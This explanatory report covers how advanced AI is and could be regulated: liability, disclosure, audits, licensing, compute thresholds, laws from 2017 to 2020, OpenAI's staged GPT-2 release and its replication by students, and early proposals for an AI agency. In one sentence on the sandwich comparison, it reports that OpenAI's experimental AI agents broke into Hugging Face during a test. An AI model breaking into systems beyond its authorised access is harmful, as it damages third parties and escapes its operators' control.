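# Licensing and regulation of advanced AI development: what governments require, what they have proposed, and whether oversight can work

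## What is a licence to build something, and why is AI said not to need one?

A regulatory licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids, and the authority can refuse or revoke it. Doctors need one to practise, and utilities need one to run a nuclear reactor. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build models, which are computer programs that acquire their abilities from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Critics of the industry complain that a company can build and release even the most capable models without asking anyone's permission. Academics, legislators and several heads of AI companies have proposed some form of licence, but opponents think it would be unworkable or would favour the largest firms.

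The complaint often comes with a comparison. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's press release of 2 December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quoted him calling US AI companies "less regulated than restaurants". The next day, a Euronews article by Davies (2025) used a similar comparison in its headline, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Tegmark gave a longer version in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), published on 5 December. He said that somebody who wants to open a sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check the kitchen before the first sale, while somebody who wants to release superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, needs no inspector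 and no approval.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of present-day AI, had already compared AI rules with those for a sandwich in a TED talk on 8 April 2025. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), he said that billions of dollars were going into building machines smarter than people, with less regulation than a sandwich. An interviewer raised the comparison with Tegmark again on 30 July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, days after OpenAI admitted that its experimental AI agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Tegmark answered that getting rid of food inspectors would make New Yorkers worry about Salmonella at every restaurant. A variant of the comparison uses a hairdresser, who in the United States generally needs a state licence, with set hours of training and an examination.

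However, the inspector and the state board make fairly modest checks. The inspector checks a kitchen against a hygiene code and the board checks a person's training, but neither assesses the sandwich or the haircut. In the Tech Brew interview, Tegmark asked for something much stricter: "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, with companies having to convince experts that a model is safe before they sell it. Someone could accept the comparison and still reject the remedy, because there are many kinds of regulation between these modest checks and FDA-style approval.

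### From liability to prior approval

The weakest tool is general liability. Someone who is harmed sues, and a court decides whether the product's maker must pay. No official reviews the product beforehand, so the system relies on the threat of damages to discourage harm. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cited that threat in a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the leading AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that they should stop pretending to need an approval process that supersedes it.

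The usual reply, given in an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a harm that somebody can pay for afterwards, and a catastrophe is not that sort of harm. Each side is partly right. Liability gives a company reason to prevent harms that it has the assets to pay for and that victims can prove it caused, but little reason to prevent others. Legislators have also tended to wait for damage before acting. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives the example of black lung, a disease of coal miners that was known by the mid-19th century, while federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969.

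Disclosure is the next step up. A company must publish certain facts, such as what data went into a system or how it performs on tests, and the public draws its own conclusions. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal and technical study from Stanford by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, explains why lawmakers like this tool. The regulator needs little expertise because the company gathers the information, and legislators can agree on disclosure more easily than on a ban. They can make the police disclose their use of facial recognition if they agree that the public ought to know, even if they don't agree that its harms outweigh its benefits. But lawmakers can also require companies to disclose facts that nobody has. For example, US federal guidelines for algorithmic impact assessments call on developers to outline a project's potential effects in advance, though it is doubtful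 that they can.

Under a registration or notification rule, a company tells a government authority that it exists, or that it is about to do something, and carries on without waiting for consent. This helps officials work out which system an accident report refers to and whom to contact about it. It may also change behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

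An audit goes further, because an outsider examines the company or its product against a standard. Suitable auditors are hard to find. In late 2023 Guha and colleagues judged that no US agency was in a position to audit AI systems, and fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs had gone into public service the year before. Private auditors exist, but their independence is hard to guarantee when the audited firm pays them. The duty to audit can also fall on a system's user instead of its builder, as it does in New York City for employers who use automated hiring tools.

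Licensing, or prior approval, makes an activity unlawful until an authority has reviewed the evidence and agreed to it. When such a regime governs a product, it is called "approval regulation". Official labels are a poor guide to which tool a government is using. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, for example, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before deciding, so registration is effectively a licence. In most cases, a requirement is a licence if the company must wait for a decision and the authority can refuse.

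### Prior approval in three industries

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first submit a plan to the FDA for testing it on people, which the agency can halt. Later it must apply to market the drug and show through controlled clinical trials that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks. The application also includes manufacturing details and a draft label. The FDA can inspect the factory, ask for another trial or refuse approval, and it can withdraw an approval years later.

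An aircraft manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aeroplane. The manufacturer must show by calculation, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published airworthiness standards. Its own staff do much of the checking, under powers the FAA delegates to them. Further certificates cover the factory and each aircraft that leaves it. The FAA can withhold any of these certificates, and it can ground a type already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had the FAA in mind when he called for binding regulation of AI in mid-2026, according to the Los Angeles Times.

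Nuclear reactors require permission at the earliest stage. A utility needs a construction permit, or a combined licence to build and operate, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before building starts. It submits a safety analysis of the design, studies of the site and the environment, emergency plans and proof that it can pay. The public can comment and take part in hearings, which Guha and colleagues describe as rare among licensing regimes. The NRC can reject the site, the design or the applicant. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Cumming, wants AI companies to show that their annual risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, a figure he calls in line with reactor requirements. The NRC's own benchmark for damage to a reactor core is much looser, at about one in ten thousand per reactor per year, but core damage would also do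 far less harm than the loss of control Russell fears.

The three regimes require permission for different acts. A chemist can synthesise a new molecule without the FDA's permission, but a company needs the NRC's approval before it pours a reactor's foundations. Similarly, some AI proposals would require a licence to develop a model, and others a licence to deploy it. The argument for licensing development is that a finished model can be stolen, leak, or do harm inside the company that made it, even if it never goes on sale.

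### How a developer makes a model and offers it

At its core, a modern AI model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random. The computer takes a stretch of text, guesses the next token (a word or fragment of a word), compares the guess with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months, and further training then teaches the model to follow instructions. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

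Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, because each weight takes part in roughly two operations when the model guesses and four more when the computer corrects it. Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, had up to 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens. The largest version therefore took about

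6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Lawmakers have chosen figures such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, roughly 12 and 120 times the compute used to train Llama 2, to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators in large part because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run starts. However, the amount of compute used to train a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous it is.

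A developer can keep the finished model's weights on computers it controls and let customers send the model questions through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for abuse, change the model or switch it off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anybody can then download the model, run it privately and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already made.

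Developers can train and run models without owning the machines, by using cloud compute, which is computing power rented over a network from somebody else's data centre. The builder of a model, the owner of the chips and the user may therefore be three different parties in three countries. This matters for export licences, which are easily confused with licences to build. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, under US law, to release controlled technology to a foreign national, and officials usually decide case by case. It governs where a chip or a model may go and who may have it. Export controls can still severely restrict a developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

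AI development doesn't look much like a kitchen or a reactor, which may be part of why governments have treated it differently. *Why is AI so unregulated*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, speculates that AI escaped heavier rules because it happens on computers, and most people find it unnatural to regulate the motion of numbers. That may be right, but regulators do oversee the software that runs banks and pacemakers.

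### Barriers that are not laws, and three meanings of "unregulated"

Few people could build a frontier model even if no licence were required. The chips are expensive and come from a handful of factories, and few engineers know how to run training at this scale. The Common Dreams article reports that Anthropic alone has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier, and a duopoly can form without any licensing law.

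These are economic barriers to entry. The price of chips excludes only developers who cannot pay, however careful they are, whereas a licensing authority can reject a rich applicant with poor safety practices. Any protection that high prices provide ends once the price of a given capability falls. The cost of meeting a licence's conditions is also an economic barrier, and a heavier one for small firms.

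People use the word "unregulated" in at least three senses. Taken literally, it means that no law applies to AI companies. Tegmark came close to saying this when he told CNBC, as quoted by MIT News, that AI is the only industry that is "completely unregulated". One binding statute, or one successful lawsuit over a defective model, would refute the literal claim.

A narrower claim is that many laws may affect AI, but none regulates the building of models itself. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe the US federal government in roughly these terms in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They say Washington has accumulated "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other purposes and other industries. They adapt the term from programming, where debt refers to shortcuts that cause more problems over time. To disprove the narrower claim, a law would have to impose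 duties on a developer because it trains or releases a model. Privacy and employment laws don't do this, even if they bind an AI company tightly. Neither does a rule for hospitals that use a diagnostic model, because its duties fall on the user.

The remaining sense is that nobody has to ask permission first, as in the Times Square story. The claim would still be true in a country that made developers publish safety plans, notify an agency, submit to audits and pay heavy fines. It would be false only if developers had to wait for a consent that an authority could refuse. In his interview with Tech Brew, Tegmark moved from "basically not regulated at all" to the absence of approvals within a few sentences, and much of the public argument mixes the two claims in the same way. Later sections test each of these claims separately, first against the law as it stood from 2017 to 2020 and then against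 the law as it stands now.

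## What rules applied to AI between 2017 and 2020?

By 2020 some laws applied to AI. They imposed duties on European banks that let software refuse loans, US companies that sold diagnostic software, and Illinois employers that used algorithms to assess recorded job interviews. But these laws governed personal data, particular products and particular uses. None required a company to ask an authority for permission before it trained or published a general-purpose language model. OpenAI therefore had to decide for itself what to do when it built such a model in 2019 and worried that people would misuse it.

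### Personal data and automated decisions

The broadest of these laws was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies when an organisation handles information about identifiable people, whether or not it uses AI, and it covers foreign organisations that sell to people in the EU or monitor them. The organisation needs a lawful ground for using the data, such as consent. For the most serious breaches, regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

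Article 22 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation needs safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An online lender that relies on the contract exception must therefore let a rejected applicant reach a human, put their case and contest the result.

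Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer makes the decision with the software's advice. In 2018, European regulators tried to stop lenders from avoiding the rule by having an officer rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Their guidance says that the officer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The duties under Article 22 fall on the organisation that makes the decision, which is usually the software's user. A developer also has duties under the GDPR if it trains a model on personal data. Before any high-risk processing, it must assess the risks to the people concerned and, if it can't reduce them sufficiently, consult the data-protection authority. The authority then has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing. This was probably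 the closest that any general law came to requiring prior approval of AI development. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so a developer that trained a model on text containing none had no duties under it, regardless of how capable the model was.

### A program that needed the FDA's permission

The United States had no general privacy law of this kind. Its regulators applied their own sectors' laws, most of which did not mention AI. Lenders had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, even if a statistical model had produced it. California required a permit to test driverless cars on public roads. Companies needed the FDA's consent before they could sell diagnostic software.

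IDx, a company in Iowa, had developed a program, IDx-DR, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures to a server. Within minutes, the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). No specialist reviews the result. Because IDx intended the program to diagnose disease, US law treated it as a medical device. The company applied through the FDA's De Novo pathway, for novel devices of low to moderate risk.

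IDx filed on 12 January 2018, submitting the results of a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. IDx gave the camera operators, who had never photographed an eye before, four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the program's results. IDx had set two thresholds in advance, with the FDA's requirements in mind. The program had to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, and 82.5 per cent specificity, the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears. It detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, or 87.4 per cent, and its specificity was 89.5 per cent.

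The margin on sensitivity was fairly thin. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) is the published report of the trial and has an author affiliated with IDx. It calculates that sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7 per cent if the program had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked an expert grading. But it also cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients by eye caught only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard.

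The FDA (2018) permitted sales of IDx's retinal diagnostic software on 11 April 2018, 89 days after the application. It also created a new legal category, "retinal diagnostic software device", listed in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Makers of such software must supply clinical evidence, a training programme for operators and warnings on the label. They also need a protocol that specifies how large a change to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness. If IDx changes its algorithm by more than that, it must notify the FDA and get clearance before selling the new version.

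So at least one AI developer needed the FDA's permission in 2018, and the agency could have refused. But IDx-DR was unusually easy to judge, because it did one job, expert readers could establish the right answer for nearly every patient, and a numerical threshold could separate a pass from a fail. The FDA's authority also depended on the maker's intended use. A company that trained a general language model and made no medical claims for it did not need the FDA's consent, even if doctors later asked the model about their patients.

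### Rules for governments, employers and people who run bots

Some governments restricted their own use of AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in force since 1 April 2019, covers federal systems that make or recommend administrative decisions about the public. Departments had until April 2020 to comply. Before a system goes into service, the department must complete an impact assessment questionnaire. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

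At Level I, where effects are slight and reversible, the department must explain common results, which it can do on a web page of frequently asked questions. At Level II and above, it must get an outside review of the system, for example from an academic, and explain individual refusals. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A Level IV system, whose decisions may have irreversible effects, cannot operate without approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

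Under the Level IV rule, a government department needed approval before using a system. The directive excluded national security systems and systems in test environments. It affected companies that sold proprietary software to departments only indirectly, by requiring the government to retain a right to access and test what it bought.

In May 2019, San Francisco banned city departments, including the police, from acquiring or using facial recognition. The ordinance also required departments to get approval from the city's elected Board of Supervisors before buying other surveillance technology. It did not apply to private companies or to federal agencies at the airport, so a San Francisco firm could still develop facial recognition and sell it elsewhere.

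Two state laws applied to private users. One, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, took effect on 1 January 2020. An employer that uses AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews must tell them beforehand, explain how the AI works and what characteristics it considers, and get their consent. Applicants can also have their videos deleted within 30 days of a request, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the Act. As passed, the Act set no penalty for employers who ignored it. It also did not require software vendors to provide the explanation, although employers would often have had to get it from them.

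California's bot disclosure law, in force from July 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an online account whose posts are all or almost all automated. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law applies to the person who uses the bot and places no duties on whoever made the language model that writes its messages.

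### Export law

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 could have reached much further into AI development. It instructed the US government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology it might control, including AI. The list mentioned neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing, which together covered most of the field.

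The control on AI software that followed on 6 January 2020 was very narrow. It applied to programs designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar geographic data. A program was covered only if it let a user pick out objects such as vehicles or houses, standardised their size, colour and orientation, trained the network on these examples, and then found more of the same objects in other images. A company needed a licence to send such a program to any country except Canada. The Commerce Department used a classification that would lapse after a year unless renewed.

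A US company could still write this software and sell it to American customers without a licence. In 2020, six years before the order against Anthropic, a developer of general language models had little reason to think about export law.

### Policies that created no duties for developers

Governments also published a good deal of AI policy in these years that wasn't binding on developers. China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It was mainly an industrial strategy, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and build a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan gave developers no new rules to follow in 2017, but it called for China to have its first AI laws and some capacity to assess and control the safety of AI systems by 2025.

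In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI with the support of its 36 members and six other governments. The principles call for AI to be fair, transparent, robust and safe, and for the organisations behind it to be accountable. They are recommendations, and countries face no penalty for ignoring them.

US policy leaned away from new rules. President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of 11 February 2019 directed federal agencies to promote AI research and adoption. It also ordered the White House budget office to write guidance on how agencies should regulate AI and to consider ways to reduce barriers to its use.

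The budget office published the guidance on 17 November 2020. It told agencies to ask, before regulating an AI application, whether existing rules already dealt with the problem and whether the benefits of a new rule would justify its costs. They were to compare the AI with whatever it would replace, including the errors people make, and to consider what would be lost by going without it. They were also to consider milder options such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards. Agencies could still conclude that a rule was necessary, and they were to weigh fairness, transparency and safety too. But the budget office warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard.

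This approach makes sense for a product like IDx-DR, which can be compared with an ophthalmologist. It is much harder to apply to a model that will write essays, computer code and spam, because there is no single thing to compare it with. The guidance was about "narrow" AI, which does specialised tasks, and the budget office set aside "general" AI, at or above human level, as more theoretical. A large language model fits neither description well. By then OpenAI had let outside developers use GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of the one it had hesitated to release in 2019.

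### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2 three days after Trump signed his executive order. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a user's opening text coherently for a page or more, but it needed a few attempts. Even on subjects that its training data covered well, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

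OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a technical paper and a version with 117 million weights, less than a tenth of the full size. No authority had asked it to withhold anything. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It wanted governments to monitor AI's effects and capabilities more systematically, but did not suggest that they should approve releases.

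Some people disliked how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-2. The EFF, a digital rights group, said the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and objected to hints of danger without evidence. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai blog, made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, though its author did not claim to know the right answer.

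OpenAI released the rest in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million weights, partly because it believed many others could already train something similar, and shared larger versions privately with researchers. (It later corrected the sizes of the two smallest models to 124 million and 355 million.) The 774-million version followed in August. By then OpenAI had arranged for four research institutions to study the models, and had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had first selected the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

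The full model came out in November. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although a research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. It put more weight on another survey by Cornell, in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because the difference was small. But OpenAI had set that baseline itself three months earlier, and a developer that always compares its next model with its last one can end up releasing quite a dangerous model through a series of small steps.

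### Two students make a copy

Between OpenAI's August release and its release of the full model in November, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and two other Brown University researchers announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated it and made the weights available. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no previous experience of language modelling.

The students first rebuilt the training data. OpenAI had said it used web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so they collected similar links, extracted the text and removed duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. They then took the published code for Grover, a similar model from another research group, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, but hardly had to adjust its settings. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI reported for GPT-2.

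Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000. This was the estimated value of the cloud compute, which Google provided free to the students through a research programme. The figure is plausible, since Willison (2026) quotes a later estimate of about $43,000 for OpenAI's original training run.

The students argued that withholding GPT-2 could only work if it was hard to copy, and that an "overwhelming number" of people could copy it. That somewhat overstates the number, since few people in 2019 could get $50,000 of computing power from Google. But more than five other groups had copied the model, and one public copy was enough to end OpenAI's control over who had a model like GPT-2. OpenAI's caution had therefore delayed that loss of control by between six and nine months. The students' dataset, OpenWebText, was still in use in 2023, when it reached about 1.2 million downloads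 in a single month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had also used it to develop RoBERTa, the language model on which OpenAI built its detector for GPT-2's text.

### Could any authority have stopped GPT-2?

No US agency had a clear power to block the release of GPT-2. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but OpenAI was giving the model away and had publicised its risks. The FDA had no role because GPT-2 had no medical purpose. The Commerce Department's rule on satellite imagery came too late and covered a different kind of software, and US export regulations generally exempt software that its owner has published. OpenAI testified before Congress about synthetic media in 2019. People had proposed agencies with the power to block a model's release, but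 Congress had not created one.

European data-protection authorities had perhaps the best claim to jurisdiction over GPT-2. The eight million web pages used to train it must have contained a great deal of personal information, and these authorities can order an organisation to stop processing such information. Italy's authority did roughly this to OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. But it is unclear whether the GDPR applied to an American laboratory with no European customers for GPT-2. An order would also have addressed the privacy of people named on those pages, rather than OpenAI's concerns about spam and propaganda.

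An order against OpenAI would not have bound the two students. To prevent the copy, an authority would also have needed power over the students or over Google, which had no legal duty to find out what people were training on its machines. Users were easier to regulate. For example, California's bot law would have applied to anyone who used GPT-2 to run undisclosed bots before an election in the state.

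The compute thresholds in later laws would have missed GPT-2 by a wide margin. Its training text came to 40 gigabytes, or about 10 billion tokens. By the standard estimate, one pass through that text with 1.5 billion weights takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^10) = 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI did not give the number of passes in its announcement, but even a hundred would have used only about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold.

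## What regulation was proposed in those years, and why did no licence to build follow?

By the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, people had proposed certifying AI systems, registering robots and creating an agency that could keep a dangerous algorithm off the market. None of these proposals would have made OpenAI ask permission before it trained the model. Nearly all the proposed duties would have applied only once a company sold a system or used it on people, and one bill in Congress would only have created a committee.

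### A certificate that companies could do without

Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, wanted to use the courts to get companies to seek approval voluntarily. His *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency of specialists would certify AI systems as safe. To get a certificate, a company would test its system and give the agency the complete source code, the test results and a description of the hardware and software it had run on. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system against published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm and whether humans could keep control. It could also limit a certificate to certain settings.

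A company could still sell its system without a certificate, but would be in a much worse position if sued. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning carelessness in designing, making or operating it. A person harmed by an uncertified system would only have to prove that the system caused the harm, which lawyers call strict liability. That person could also recover the full amount from any company in the chain, from the developer to the operator, and that company would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

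Suppose a company expects its product to cause $10 million of harm a year, and expects victims to be able to prove negligence for a fifth of that. It would owe $10 million a year without a certificate and $2 million with one, so it should be willing to spend up to $8 million a year on certification. If the expected harm were only $100,000 a year, the certificate would save $80,000 and the company might not seek one, so the incentive to certify grows with the expected harm. Buyers would also push developers to certify, because a hospital that used uncertified software could owe an injured patient the whole sum, even if the developer was at fault.

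Like any liability rule, the scheme would do less to prevent harms too large for anyone in the chain to pay for. Scherer didn't want to give his proposed agency the FDA's power to ban products, because he thought this would stifle innovation. But he accepted that FDA-style approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

Scherer aimed the strict liability at uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use". He wanted to shelter research from it, so companies that tested their systems under the agency's rules would be exempt. The rules might deny that exemption to tests on networked computers, or on systems "above a certain threshold of computational power". This threshold looks a little like the compute thresholds in later laws, but a developer that crossed it would only have lost its exemption. Scherer offered the scheme to start a conversation, and no legislature enacted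 it.

### An agency that could refuse

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt (2017), a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, went further and proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use. Makers would also need satisfactory measures against misuse. The agency could approve an algorithm for one purpose only, such as cruise control on highways, and punish companies that marketed it for another.

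Tutt suggested sorting algorithms into five types. Algorithms of the lowest type follow fixed instructions. "Black box" algorithms, in the middle, are difficult or impossible to predict or explain, and those of the highest type can improve themselves recursively. The agency would leave the vast majority of algorithms alone.

For a self-driving car, Tutt's sample standard required 95 per cent confidence that the algorithm would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on US roads in 2012. This is harder to show than it sounds. If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13, its chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be about e^(−1.13*n*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when

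*n* = ln(20) / 1.13 ≈ 2.65.

So even a car with a perfect record would have to drive about 265 million miles to pass. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12 years. Driving is a relatively easy case, because people agree on what a fatal accident is and governments count them, but nobody had a comparable figure for a model that writes text.

Tutt expected people to say it was too soon to regulate. He replied that algorithms were developing so fast that "too soon" could almost immediately become "too late". He also considered leaving regulation to existing agencies, but the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a drone, and two agencies might then regulate it differently.

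Tutt's main evidence was the history of the FDA. In 1937 an American manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, to make it easier for children to swallow. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The following year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Tutt hoped Congress could learn from this history and regulate algorithms before they caused a similar disaster.

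Tutt wanted the agency to supervise development as well, but his proposal required approval only for distribution, sale and deployment. Congress did not create the agency, and even if it had, a laboratory could have trained a self-improving system without approval under Tutt's wording.

### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation. Members passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the legislative tracking site Parltrack. It asked the Commission to consider an EU-wide register of advanced robots, for specific categories that needed one, and called for an EU agency to provide technical, ethical and regulatory expertise.

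Only physical products would have required registration. The resolution's list of a smart robot's characteristics included "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded a language model on a server. The ability to learn from experience was optional, so a simple machine with a body could have qualified.

An annex to the resolution contained a "licence for designers", which was a list of principles. It told designers, for example, to include kill switches and to get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. It did not give any authority the power to grant or withdraw the licence. The resolution also stated that rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics".

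Most of the controversy was about one item in a list of options for compensating victims. Members of the Parliament worried that if a robot learned from its own experience, a victim might not be able to trace the harm to a mistake by the robot's maker, owner or user. They asked the Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Scherer had mentioned a similar idea, in which an AI system could own assets and be sued, much as a company can.

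Critics feared that manufacturers would use this status to escape liability. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported that more than 150 experts had written to the Commission calling the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that signed the letter, said the experts still supported an EU law on robots that would protect human rights and limit risks.

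The Commission could refuse to propose a law but had to give reasons if it did, as EUbusiness noted before the vote. According to the National Law Review, the Commission's May 2017 response concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. The EU did not set up the register or the robotics agency. In October 2020 the Parliament itself abandoned electronic personhood in a new resolution, which said that AI systems have no legal personality.

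### Musk asks for rules before the harm

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and had co-founded OpenAI, put the case for early regulation to a much larger audience. Scherer quotes him as saying in 2014 that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight" of AI. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. He said that governments normally regulate an industry after something has gone wrong and the public has complained for years, but that with AI this would be too late.

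Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations. Puzzled, he asked Musk what rules he had in mind when nobody yet knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a government agency should first learn about the technology and then write the rules. He was therefore proposing an agency that would later decide who had to do what, without specifying what would trigger regulation.

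Others soon replied to Musk. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change, arguing that a rule either changes something people are doing now or has no effect. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible. That September, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, argued in the New York Times that governments should regulate the effects of AI systems rather than the field itself. He proposed that an AI system should be subject to the same laws as its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and get permission before keeping or sharing confidential information.

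Brooks's question was fair in 2017, since Musk had not described any conduct that a law could prohibit. But it was not a good argument against the agency Musk had suggested, because the agency's first job would have been to answer that question.

### Two bills in Congress

In December 2017 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to set up an advisory committee on AI. The committee would have studied competitiveness, jobs, bias and other subjects and reported within about a year and a half. The bill would have placed no duties on developers. It expired without a vote at the end of that Congress, but a law that took effect in January 2021 created a similar committee.

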